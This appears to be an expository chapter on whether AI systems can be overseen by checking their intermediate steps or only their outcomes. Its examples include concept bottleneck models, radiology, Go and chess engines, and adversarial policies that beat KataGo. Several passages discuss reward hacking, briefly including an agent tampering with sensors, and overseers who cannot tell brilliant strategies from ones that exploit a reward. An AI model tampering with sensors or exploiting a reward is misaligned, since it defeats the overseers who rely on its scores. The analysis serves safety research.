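*Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar search. In one example, a language model wrote hypotheses about what distinguishes fake hotel reviews from real ones. A model then used each hypothesis to classify labelled reviews. Hypotheses were scored on accuracy, with a bonus for those tested only a few times, and the examples they got wrong were used to generate new hypotheses.

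The researchers then tested 60 people, giving some of them three of the most useful hypotheses and the others none. Accuracy at detecting fake reviews was about 57% without the hypotheses and 65% with them. For spotting stories written by AI, it was about 59% without them and 73% with them. These are useful gains from a few sentences of advice, but people used the hypotheses only at the end, after a model had done all the testing during the search.

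Nobody rated the hypotheses for plausibility during the search either, but Liu and colleagues did try a loose substitute: revising them using published research. With one of their two language models, this raised accuracy on fake reviews from 75.2% to 77.8%. On one set of AI-written stories, it lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 55.3%. People's existing beliefs about a subject can evidently make the notes worse, and imitative generalisation formally uses those beliefs to choose the notes.

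### Notes that nobody can read or write

Breed guides and hotel reviews need only a page or so. Notes that match everything a large network has learned might have to be as long as a library, and searching for good ones could be much harder than ordinary training. A developer who can get better predictions from the plain network would then have little reason to look for them.

People also couldn't read notes of that length. One suggestion is to have two AI systems debate what the notes imply about a particular case, with each citing short passages to a human judge. This may work for making predictions, because a prediction about a single photograph of a dog needs only a few passages. Judging whether the notes as a whole are plausible is harder. If they contain 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%. In practice the claims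 will depend on one another, so a judge can't simply multiply their probabilities.

Checking the claims in small groups isn't enough either, as a small version of the parity problem shows. Suppose someone tosses two coins, and the notes contain three claims: the first coin landed heads, the second landed heads, and the two coins differ. Each claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each pair has a 25% chance of both being true, but all three can't be true. If the third claim is changed to "the two coins match", these probabilities stay the same, but all three claims are now true 25% of the time. A judge who saw only one or two claims at a time could not tell the possible set from the impossible one.

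Some knowledge may also be hard to write down, however long the description. Researchers have taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from a chess-playing network. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues attempted something similar with photographs of the retina in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). Networks can tell a patient's sex from these photographs, which ophthalmologists can't do. The researchers trained a network on the task, studied images of what it responded to, and wrote down 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Five of these held up in two further sets of photographs. For instance, male eyes had more branches in their blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc.

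After about 15 minutes of training on these differences, 26 ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% to 65.9% at picking the male eye from a pair. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved by almost the same amount, from 52.0% to 66.2%. The training included 50 practice pairs with the answers given, so the written descriptions may not explain all of the improvement.

The trainees did about as well as the network that the differences came from, which put pairs in the right order 66% of the time on one test set and 73% on another. But Delavari and colleagues also cite a network trained on nearly 1.8 million photographs that did so 97% of the time. The photographs therefore contain far more information about sex than the five written differences convey.

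For cases like this, the notes could include the network itself, with each part labelled by what it detects. A person wouldn't need to describe a floppy ear in words if one part of the network reliably responded to floppy ears. The difficulty would then be labelling the parts correctly. If a part that detects snow were labelled "husky", it would predict the old husky photographs just as well. Someone inspecting the network might notice that this part responds without input from the parts for ears, tail and coat, but only if those parts are labelled correctly.

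## Reading medical images with and without intermediate findings

Radiologists have a large shared vocabulary, which chick sexers lacked. They learn to look for findings such as a narrowed joint or a bone spur, and a colleague can check the findings listed in a report. But they also describe having hunches before they identify any finding. Researchers have studied both parts of the skill and have trained neural networks with and without findings as intermediate steps.

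### What radiologists see in half a second

Experienced radiologists sometimes feel that a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested whether these hunches contain any information. Across four experiments, 49 breast radiologists saw images for half a second each and rated how abnormal they looked. In three of the experiments, they also clicked on an outline of the breast where they thought the problem was. The images came from 120 cases, half of them with cancer. The team chose subtle cancers and left out calcifications because radiologists can be expected to spot the bright white dots they produce.

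With whole images, the radiologists scored slightly above 1.0 on d′, which measures how many standard deviations separate the ratings of normal and abnormal images. A score of 0 means guessing. At 1.0, someone shown one image of each kind would pick the abnormal one about 76% of the time. Yet the radiologists couldn't say where the abnormality was. In the first experiment, 21% of their clicks landed on it, compared with 18% expected from random clicking.

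They also beat chance when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one, and even with small patches of breast that contained no tumour. A patch covered about an eighth of the breast and gave a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40, which is enough to pick the abnormal one of a pair about 60% of the time. If eight patches carry independent evidence, their scores combine like this:

d′ (whole breast) = √8 × d′ (one patch)

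That gives 0.9 to 1.1, close to what the radiologists achieved with whole images, so the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole breast. A supervisor would gain little from checking the patches one at a time, even though they could be called a decomposition, because each verdict is barely better than chance.

It may still be possible to describe the signal. Evans and colleagues found that blurring the images cut d′ from 1.06 to 0.26, so the signal was mostly in the fine detail. It didn't seem to be breast density, since other radiologists' density ratings hardly correlated with the ratings of abnormality. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* reports that texture measurements can predict radiologists' impressions at first glance, which is a start on describing what they see.

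Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, showed 23 radiologists 200 mammograms, including 40 that had no visible sign of cancer but came from women who later developed it. The median radiologist rated such an image as more suspicious than a normal one in about 55% of pairs, compared with 81% when the cancer was visible. The effect is small, since chance is 50%, but 20 of the 23 radiologists did better than chance.

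Radiologists' first impressions are too unreliable to use for diagnosing cancer. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images twice. Only 13 were consistent enough to meet the minimum standard of reliability, none reached the level that counts as good, and agreement between different radiologists was poor. Researchers also dispute whether radiologists sense an abnormality without knowing where it is. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* cites an experiment in which radiologists needed only a quarter of a second to detect and locate a mass. If that result is right, some of the apparently holistic skill is very fast searching.

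### Pigeons and food pellets

Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, trained pigeons to classify breast tissue without any of the explanation that radiologists get in lectures. A hungry pigeon saw a magnified slide on a touchscreen, pecked at it, and then chose between a blue and a yellow button, one for cancer and the other for benign tissue. A correct choice earned a food pellet. After a wrong choice, the same slide came back until the bird got it right.

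Each bird began with 24 slides and did 144 trials a day. Accuracy rose from 50% to 85% in 15 days. The researchers then mixed in slides that the birds had never seen, and gave food for either answer so that the test couldn't teach them. The birds got 85% of the new slides right and 87% of the familiar ones. Outcome supervision alone had produced a skill that carried over to new cases. The slides were fairly easy, though, and colour helped. Another group of birds, trained on slides with the colour and brightness differences removed, learned those slides but did noticeably worse on new ones.

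The birds found mammograms harder. They averaged 84% on familiar images and 72% on new ones when looking for specks of calcium. Telling malignant masses from benign ones is also difficult for trained radiologists. After 80 days of training on this task, two birds reached about 80% and the other two about 60%. On new images, the birds averaged 50% on the first day and 44% over the next four days, because they had memorised the training images. Someone who saw only the training scores would have thought that the best two birds were learning to recognise cancer.

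### A network that must name its findings

Nobody can ask a pigeon to list what it saw before it pecks, but one can build a network that has to. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for arthritis of the knee, which radiologists grade on a standard scale. Their model has two parts:

findings = g(X-ray)

grade = f(findings)

The first part, g, is an image network that outputs ten numbers, each standing for a finding that a radiologist would recognise, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The second part, f, is a much smaller network that predicts the grade from those ten numbers alone. The ten findings are called the "bottleneck" because everything the model uses from the X-ray passes through them.

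The training data were 36,369 X-rays for which radiologists had recorded both the findings and the grade. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the radiologists' findings. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's imperfect outputs. In joint training, both parts learn together and minimise

total error = error in the grade + λ × error in the findings

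where λ sets how much the findings matter. A very small λ gives something close to ordinary end-to-end training, in which nobody tells the network what its intermediate numbers should mean.

On a scale from 0 to 3, the end-to-end network had a typical error of 0.441. The bottleneck models had errors of 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with the other two methods, so requiring findings did not reduce accuracy. The sequential model matched the end-to-end network with about a quarter of the data. On a second task, identifying 200 species of bird from attributes such as wing colour, the bottleneck models were less accurate. They got between 19.9% and 24.3% of the photographs wrong, compared with 17.5% for the end-to-end network.

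The findings were also much harder to recover after training. When Koh and colleagues tried to read them out of an end-to-end network, the average error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 in the bottleneck models. A developer who wants checkable steps probably has to train the network to produce them.

The main attraction is that a person can correct a step. If g reports a bone spur that is really a flaw in the image, a radiologist can overwrite that number, and f will calculate a new grade. Correcting two findings reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers simulated the radiologist by copying in the recorded findings, so this result assumes a clinician who always agrees with the record. In a joint model with λ set to 0.01, replacing the model's ten numbers with the true values made the grades slightly worse, because those numbers didn't match the real findings closely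 enough.

The knee is a favorable example for premise 2 because doctors use these findings to assign the grade, so the decomposition existed before anyone built a network. By contrast, whether a lump is malignant doesn't depend on a list of findings that experts agreed on.

### What else passes through the bottleneck

Within a year, other researchers had doubts about whether the models were really using the findings. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, retrained them on the same X-rays with only one finding in the bottleneck. A single finding says fairly little about the grade, so the predictions should have become much worse. They compared each model with a predictor that received the radiologists' own findings:

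| What predicts the grade | Error with all ten findings | Error with one finding |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologists' findings | 0.16 | 0.59–0.80 |
| Independent model | 0.44 | 0.58–0.79 |
| Sequential model | 0.42 | 0.56–0.76 |
| Joint model | 0.42 | 0.44–0.50 |

The joint model did almost as well with one finding as with ten. It did far better than the true value of that one finding allows, so its single number must have contained other information about the knee, which researchers call leakage. The first column is more encouraging, because the ten true findings nearly determine the grade. The independent model uses the same f as the top row, so the gap between 0.44 and 0.16 comes entirely from misread findings, which a supervisor could correct.

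Training the parts separately reduces leakage but doesn't always stop it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one network to predict whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two predictions. The images included no 4s or 5s, so both predictions should always have been "no". The second network should therefore have done no better than chance, but it got 69% right.

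It could do this because the reports were probabilities. One digit may look slightly more like a 4 than another, and such small differences help identify the digit. Rounding every report to yes or no removes most of this information, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together still convey a surprising amount about the image.

Leakage, in which a network's score for a finding carries information beyond that finding, is a serious problem for step supervision. A radiologist who sees "bone spur: 0.7" can confirm that there is a bone spur, but can't check what other information the 0.7 carries, so the answer still depends on something nobody inspected even when each step passes inspection. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of teaching networks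 named concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leaked information about the final answer from leaked information about other findings, and suggests that the second kind can help a model correct its own errors.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If the list omits "scales", a model limited to the listed concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles, however well it learns the rest. Espinosa Zarlenga would let the extra information through and train the model to predict well even after someone has corrected every concept.

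But hardly anyone will correct every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of correcting only some concepts in models with an extra channel for unlisted information. They built 80 incomplete lists of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes one by one in 512 random orders. Even with Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, 91.2% of these sequences passed through a point where predictions were worse on average than with no corrections. The harm was usually small. Adding a penalty for corrections that make predictions worse reduced the share to 51.4% and cut the average worst-case harm by 92.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

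Even a correct change to an intermediate finding can make the final prediction worse if f has adapted to g's errors. For example, g might consistently overestimate the severity of bone spurs, and f might learn to discount those estimates. If a radiologist then enters the true value, f discounts that too.

Verghese and colleagues used synthetic data and birds, so nobody yet knows how often this would happen in a clinic. Work on medical images has focused more on obtaining the findings with little effort. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes a system that extracts them from existing reports, using lists of phrases that radiologists drew up. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) took ten findings from chest X-ray reports in a similar way. Its case studies include an ovarian ultrasound and a chest X-ray in which reducing the influence of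 an irrelevant concept corrected a wrong diagnosis. These cases illustrate debugging well, but a few selected cases can't show how often it works.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Networks trained on diagnoses alone have a different weakness. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions and tested networks on X-rays from hospitals not used in training. Performance often fell, and the networks were very good at recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

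A hypothetical example shows why that would help a network's score. Suppose two hospitals each supply 10,000 X-rays, and 30% of the patients at the first have pneumonia but only 1% at the second. A network that has learned nothing about lungs but gives every X-ray from the first hospital a higher score will rank a random sick patient above a random healthy one about 78% of the time (counting ties as half). Within either hospital, it would do no better than chance.

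The COVID-19 pandemic produced many more examples, because researchers rushed to combine X-rays from whatever sources they could find. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues found that networks for detecting COVID-19 were highly accurate on X-rays from sources they had trained on but did poorly on X-rays from new sources. The networks could pick up on differences between X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned, which researchers call shortcut learning.

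Relying on the shortcut also meets the literal definition of reward hacking, and more training on the same data won't fix it, because the shortcut does predict the labels. But a network that classifies X-rays doesn't pursue a reward by acting on the world. It can't tamper with a label, choose its patients or behave differently when it detects a test. The misleading correlation was already in the data, so testing the network on X-rays from another hospital will often expose it. An agent that interferes with a sensor, however, creates the gap between its score and the actual result, and may do so again with any other sensor it finds.

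Using named findings can reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end network got 62.7% of the test photographs wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them. An error rate near 50% is still very high, and the benefit depends on having a suitable list of attributes.

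### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

A model's unexplained success doesn't always come from a shortcut. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues published the network that ranked 97% of male–female pairs of retinal photographs correctly. The result surprised ophthalmologists, who had never noticed a difference between the sexes in such photographs. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated it.

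Later replications scored somewhat lower. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, used 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that their network was 86.5% accurate on photographs from the same study and 78.6% accurate on photographs from elsewhere. The drop suggests that the network had partly learned peculiarities of UK Biobank, but 78.6% is far too high for those peculiarities to explain all of its accuracy. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, worked with a more varied group of hospital patients, and their network ranked 80% of pairs correctly.

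Other researchers have tried to identify which features the networks use. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple statistical model that uses only named features, such as the paths of blood vessels, the colour of the retina and the shape of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. For young adults, the model ranked 77.9% of pairs correctly. Women's retinas had more green and blue than men's and a more oval disc, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the centre of vision.

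Delavari and colleagues' short course for ophthalmologists showed that people can learn some of this too. But *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive, even with heat maps that show which parts of a photograph a network relies on.

Predicting a patient's sex from a retinal photograph is a useful test case because the true answer is easy to find and certain, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the image. Researchers could therefore be confident that the signal was real long before they could describe any of it.

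### Checking a system that has no steps

A cancer diagnosis is harder to check, but hospitals can do it. The easiest precaution is to test a network on images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* criticizes developers for often skipping this step and testing on images from the same source as the training data, where any shortcut the network learned will still work. Even if the network does well at a new hospital, a trial is needed to find out what happens once radiologists start relying on it.

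The largest trial of AI in breast screening so far is MASAI, in Sweden. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported on it in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and helped them detect cancers. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, which limited the harm a bad system could do.

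Biopsies can confirm cancer in the women whom radiologists call back, but they can't detect cancers missed in the women sent home. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found between two screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the AI-supported method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. They couldn't show that it reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

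Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis, which found that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, these rates imply that screening caught about 340 cancers with AI support and 260 without it, while about 82 and 93 were found later. AI-supported screening thus caught roughly 80 more cancers, but the number found later was only about 11 lower. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have found anyway, or that would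 never have caused trouble. Catching either kind would raise sensitivity but do the patient less good.

Still, interval cancers are about as hard to fake as an outcome measure can be, because they depend on what happens to the patient and not on how convincing anyone found the image. They are also slow to measure. Developers can train on old mammograms with known outcomes, but testing how a system performs when radiologists use it requires a new trial. This trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, almost five years before the result came out.

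## Go and chess moves that experts could not justify

The Swedish screening trial needed almost five years and more than 100,000 women to produce one comparison. A program that plays Go or chess against itself can play millions of games, and the rules determine who won each one. In both games, outcome supervision has produced programs that are far stronger than any person and that have made moves top human players couldn't justify when they saw them.

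### Learning a sense of position from results

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Chess programmers long relied on hand-written rules, such as counting a queen as nine points. But according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on how computers learn games, Go was so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn from recorded games or from playing against themselves.

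In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalls that the company's AlphaGo program first learned from games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. A later program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and taught itself Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe how this kind of training works in KataGo, a freely available Go program:

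1. A neural network takes in a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search explores continuations, concentrating on the promising ones, and uses the network's estimates to judge the positions it reaches.
3. The program plays a move that the search favours, and repeats the process until the game ends.
4. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's preferences, and its winning estimates closer to the actual result.

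In AlphaZero, step 4 reduces a single error with two main parts:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move a, p(a) is the network's probability and π(a) is the share of the search that went into that move. If p(a) is 5% but the search keeps finding good continuations after that move, π(a) might reach 60%. Training then pushes p(a) towards 60%, so the next search starts from better move probabilities.

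The estimate v plays the same role as the success rate V in the earlier method of scoring steps from outcomes alone. No person judges the moves. Each move gets its own feedback from the search, which relies on estimates that the network learned from game results.

Go also avoids the problem that made parity so hard to learn from answers, because a program that gets slightly better wins slightly more often. It plays against a version of itself, so the games are close enough for a small improvement to show in the results.

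### Strong play without search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program at the time. AlphaZero still won their match, so it must have judged each position much better.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess, had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, and trained a network on those 15.3 billion estimates. The network scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without working through the opponent's replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against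 people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and it can't have done this from memory, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data.

Search still contributed to this result, because Stockfish searches before it gives an estimate. The network also did less well against other programs, with a rating of 2299. AlphaZero's own network is a better test, because it learned from game results. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between programs in which AlphaZero was rated 1992 using only its winning estimates and 2470 with search. With that gap, the version with search would score about 94% against the version without it. But the version without search still solved 82% of the puzzles, so much of the skill is in a single evaluation that comes with no reasons.

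This matters for step supervision because a search looks like a set of steps. A grandmaster can follow a line of play and confirm that each reply is sensible. But the line usually stops long before checkmate, at a position where the network estimates, say, a 57% chance of winning. The grandmaster may disagree with that estimate but can't check how the network arrived at it. The search is therefore a decomposition that fails the second condition, because people can't judge the evaluations at the ends of the lines.

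Humans have names for some of what goes into an evaluation. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many close matches between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Identifying familiar concepts helps a supervisor, but the supervisor still can't tell from a list of them whether the network has weighed them correctly in a given position.

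### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. About an hour into the second game, AlphaGo played move 37, a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that this one looked wrong because it was so far from the edge that it seemed to give the opponent territory instead of limiting it.

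Cade Metz reported in *Wired* that one of the English-language commentators, a very strong player, called it "a very surprising move" at the time. The other chuckled and said, "I thought it was a mistake." Later accounts, including Hassabis's, tend to say that the professionals called it a mistake, which is a little stronger than what Metz reported. Metz's article, as quoted in Snell's *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (2016), also says that the move might have made sense in another situation but was completely unexpected in that one. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

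AlphaGo won the game. According to Hassabis, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about 100 moves later. Some of its purpose was clear much sooner. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, Kierulf (2016) wrote on the day of the game that the move had made sense of an odd-looking exchange at move 15 and helped AlphaGo gain 10 points of territory in that area. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reported that KataGo would play the same move after making one other exchange.

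Under foresight approval, an expert would have had to approve each of AlphaGo's moves before anyone saw what it led to. *MONA* argues that no human overseer could have predicted how good Move 37 was, and an overseer who scored moves by how sensible they looked would probably have rejected it. Rejecting strong moves like this one is a real drawback of foresight approval. An overseer who had time to study AlphaGo's intended continuations might have been persuaded, since Kierulf could explain part of the idea within hours, although Kierulf had already seen how the game went.

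Winning a game doesn't show that a baffling move in it was good. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match. Go Magic reports that, judging by analysis with today's much stronger programs, the move shouldn't have worked. AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after it but failed to find the right reply. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an early move that Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) described as either an apparent mistake or an effective new idea. AlphaGo won, but that didn't settle the question, because the result depended on 280 moves. Results are a good guide to single moves only when a program can average over a huge number of games.

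### Why training on results was safe

Ruoss and colleagues report that AlphaZero's chess networks trained on 44 million games. This was practical because each game takes little compute, and acceptable because a lost game harms nobody, so AlphaZero could start with random play and lose as often as it needed to. The rules also define winning exactly, so training could not teach it to produce positions that only looked won to a judge. It practised the same game it later played against people, so there was no gap between simulation and real play.

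Few other tasks have all of these advantages. Breast screening has a fairly exact outcome, but results are slow, and a bad system could miss cancers in the meantime. A company can test software agents cheaply and harmlessly on copies of its systems, but it may struggle to define good work exactly. An exact definition of success is probably the advantage most often missing, and money can't easily make up for it, because more trials only help if someone can score them correctly.

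*MONA* notes that even among games, some define winning less clearly than others. Winning is clear in chess and fairly clear in the video game StarCraft, although people may assume unstated limits, such as how many actions a player can take per minute. In conversation or general computer use, it is hard to write down a reward that matches what people want. If an agent there gets a high score with a strategy nobody understands, it may have discovered something brilliant or reached a situation that the reward scores wrongly. *MONA* warns that people can't be expected to tell these two cases apart. In Go, by contrast, a strategy that keeps winning is good, at least against the opponents it has faced.

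Even in Go, an exact rule can produce wins that no player would respect. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It claimed one corner and left scattered stones around the rest of the board, where KataGo was dominant. KataGo then passed too early, and the opponent also passed, ending the game. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, the stones stayed and cancelled KataGo's territory, so the opponent won. It won 99.9% of its games this way when KataGo played without search.

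### A superhuman player with a blind spot

Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick and trained another opponent, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring when KataGo failed to defend it in time. This opponent won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, it lost 72% of the time. Yet the opponent was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs. Human experts have since learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

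KataGo's outcome measure was correct throughout, so its training never rewarded a false win. But KataGo had learned from games against itself, and those games evidently included too few rings of this kind to correct its judgement of them. Wang and colleagues had expected self-play to find the easy exploits and protect KataGo against them, but this exploit shows how much self-play can miss. A program's winning record is evidence about its judgement only in the kinds of positions that produced that record.

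KataGo's developer added the missing games to its training data to defend against the attack, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new variants of the same strategy that beat the updated programs. One variant won 65% of its games against a KataGo version from December 2023. Another won 56% against a version from May 2024 that was searching about 65,000 positions per move. The shapes inside the rings differed from attack to attack, but a person could easily handle all of them correctly.

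An expert approving KataGo's moves one by one would probably have caught its weakness to the ring strategy, but would probably also have rejected Move 37. Human judgement of steps and training on results miss different things, so it is worth comparing them even where results are exact. Checking one strong program against another is less informative if both learned by self-play, because the ring strategy also beat other programs that had not been exposed to it. KataGo's agreement with Move 37 is therefore good evidence, but it isn't fully independent.

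### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People may be able to learn to judge evaluations that they can't judge at first. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't, then taught some of these ideas to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

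They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers. If "White has more space" is such a direction, then positions where White has a lot of space should score high along it. To find new directions, they took positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves, since the stronger version had presumably learned something there. For each position, the search supplied the line that AlphaZero preferred and several worse ones. A computer then looked for the simplest direction v that separated them:

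minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal numbers at the same point in the preferred line and a worse line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, so making it small favours directions that use few of those numbers. The inequality can be reversed for ideas that involve avoiding something.

This produced far too many candidates. Some were familiar ideas and others applied only to a single position. The team therefore tested whether each concept could be taught. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

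The researchers next filtered the concepts for novelty. They recorded the network's internal numbers for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's positions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

Each grandmaster then worked on three or four of the surviving concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the scores without saying which player was which:

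| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move by Black, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left Black's king weaker, so the extra bishop move was useful even though it seems to waste time. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" on seeing it. He had solved none of the first four puzzles for that concept, and he solved two of the next four.

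### How much the grandmasters learned

All four players improved, but the evidence is thin. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If teaching had no effect and each change was equally likely to be up or down, at least eight of the ten changes would be upward about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That error looks too small, because the usual formula can't give less than about 0.3 for eight rises, three ties and two falls. At that minimum, the gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but it is much less certain than reported.

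There was also no control group, since every player saw AlphaZero's lines before trying the second set of puzzles. In the chick experiment, the people who got no instructions did slightly worse the second time, so the instructions clearly mattered. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, although they think such experienced players are less prone to this. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because in their written comments on the later puzzles they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another.

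The grandmasters learned from examples alone, as the method doesn't produce a name or description for any concept. When the researchers tried to describe one, they came up with roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which wouldn't help anyone choose a move. Imitative generalisation would need written notes that people could assess for plausibility. This experiment improved the grandmasters' tacit judgement but gave them no new steps to check.

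That is only modest progress for a supervisor, because even after being taught, four of the best players in the world chose AlphaZero's move in fewer than half of the puzzles. If they had approved only the moves they would have played, they would have rejected most of its choices. But the puzzles were unusually hard, and recognising a good idea is easier than finding it.

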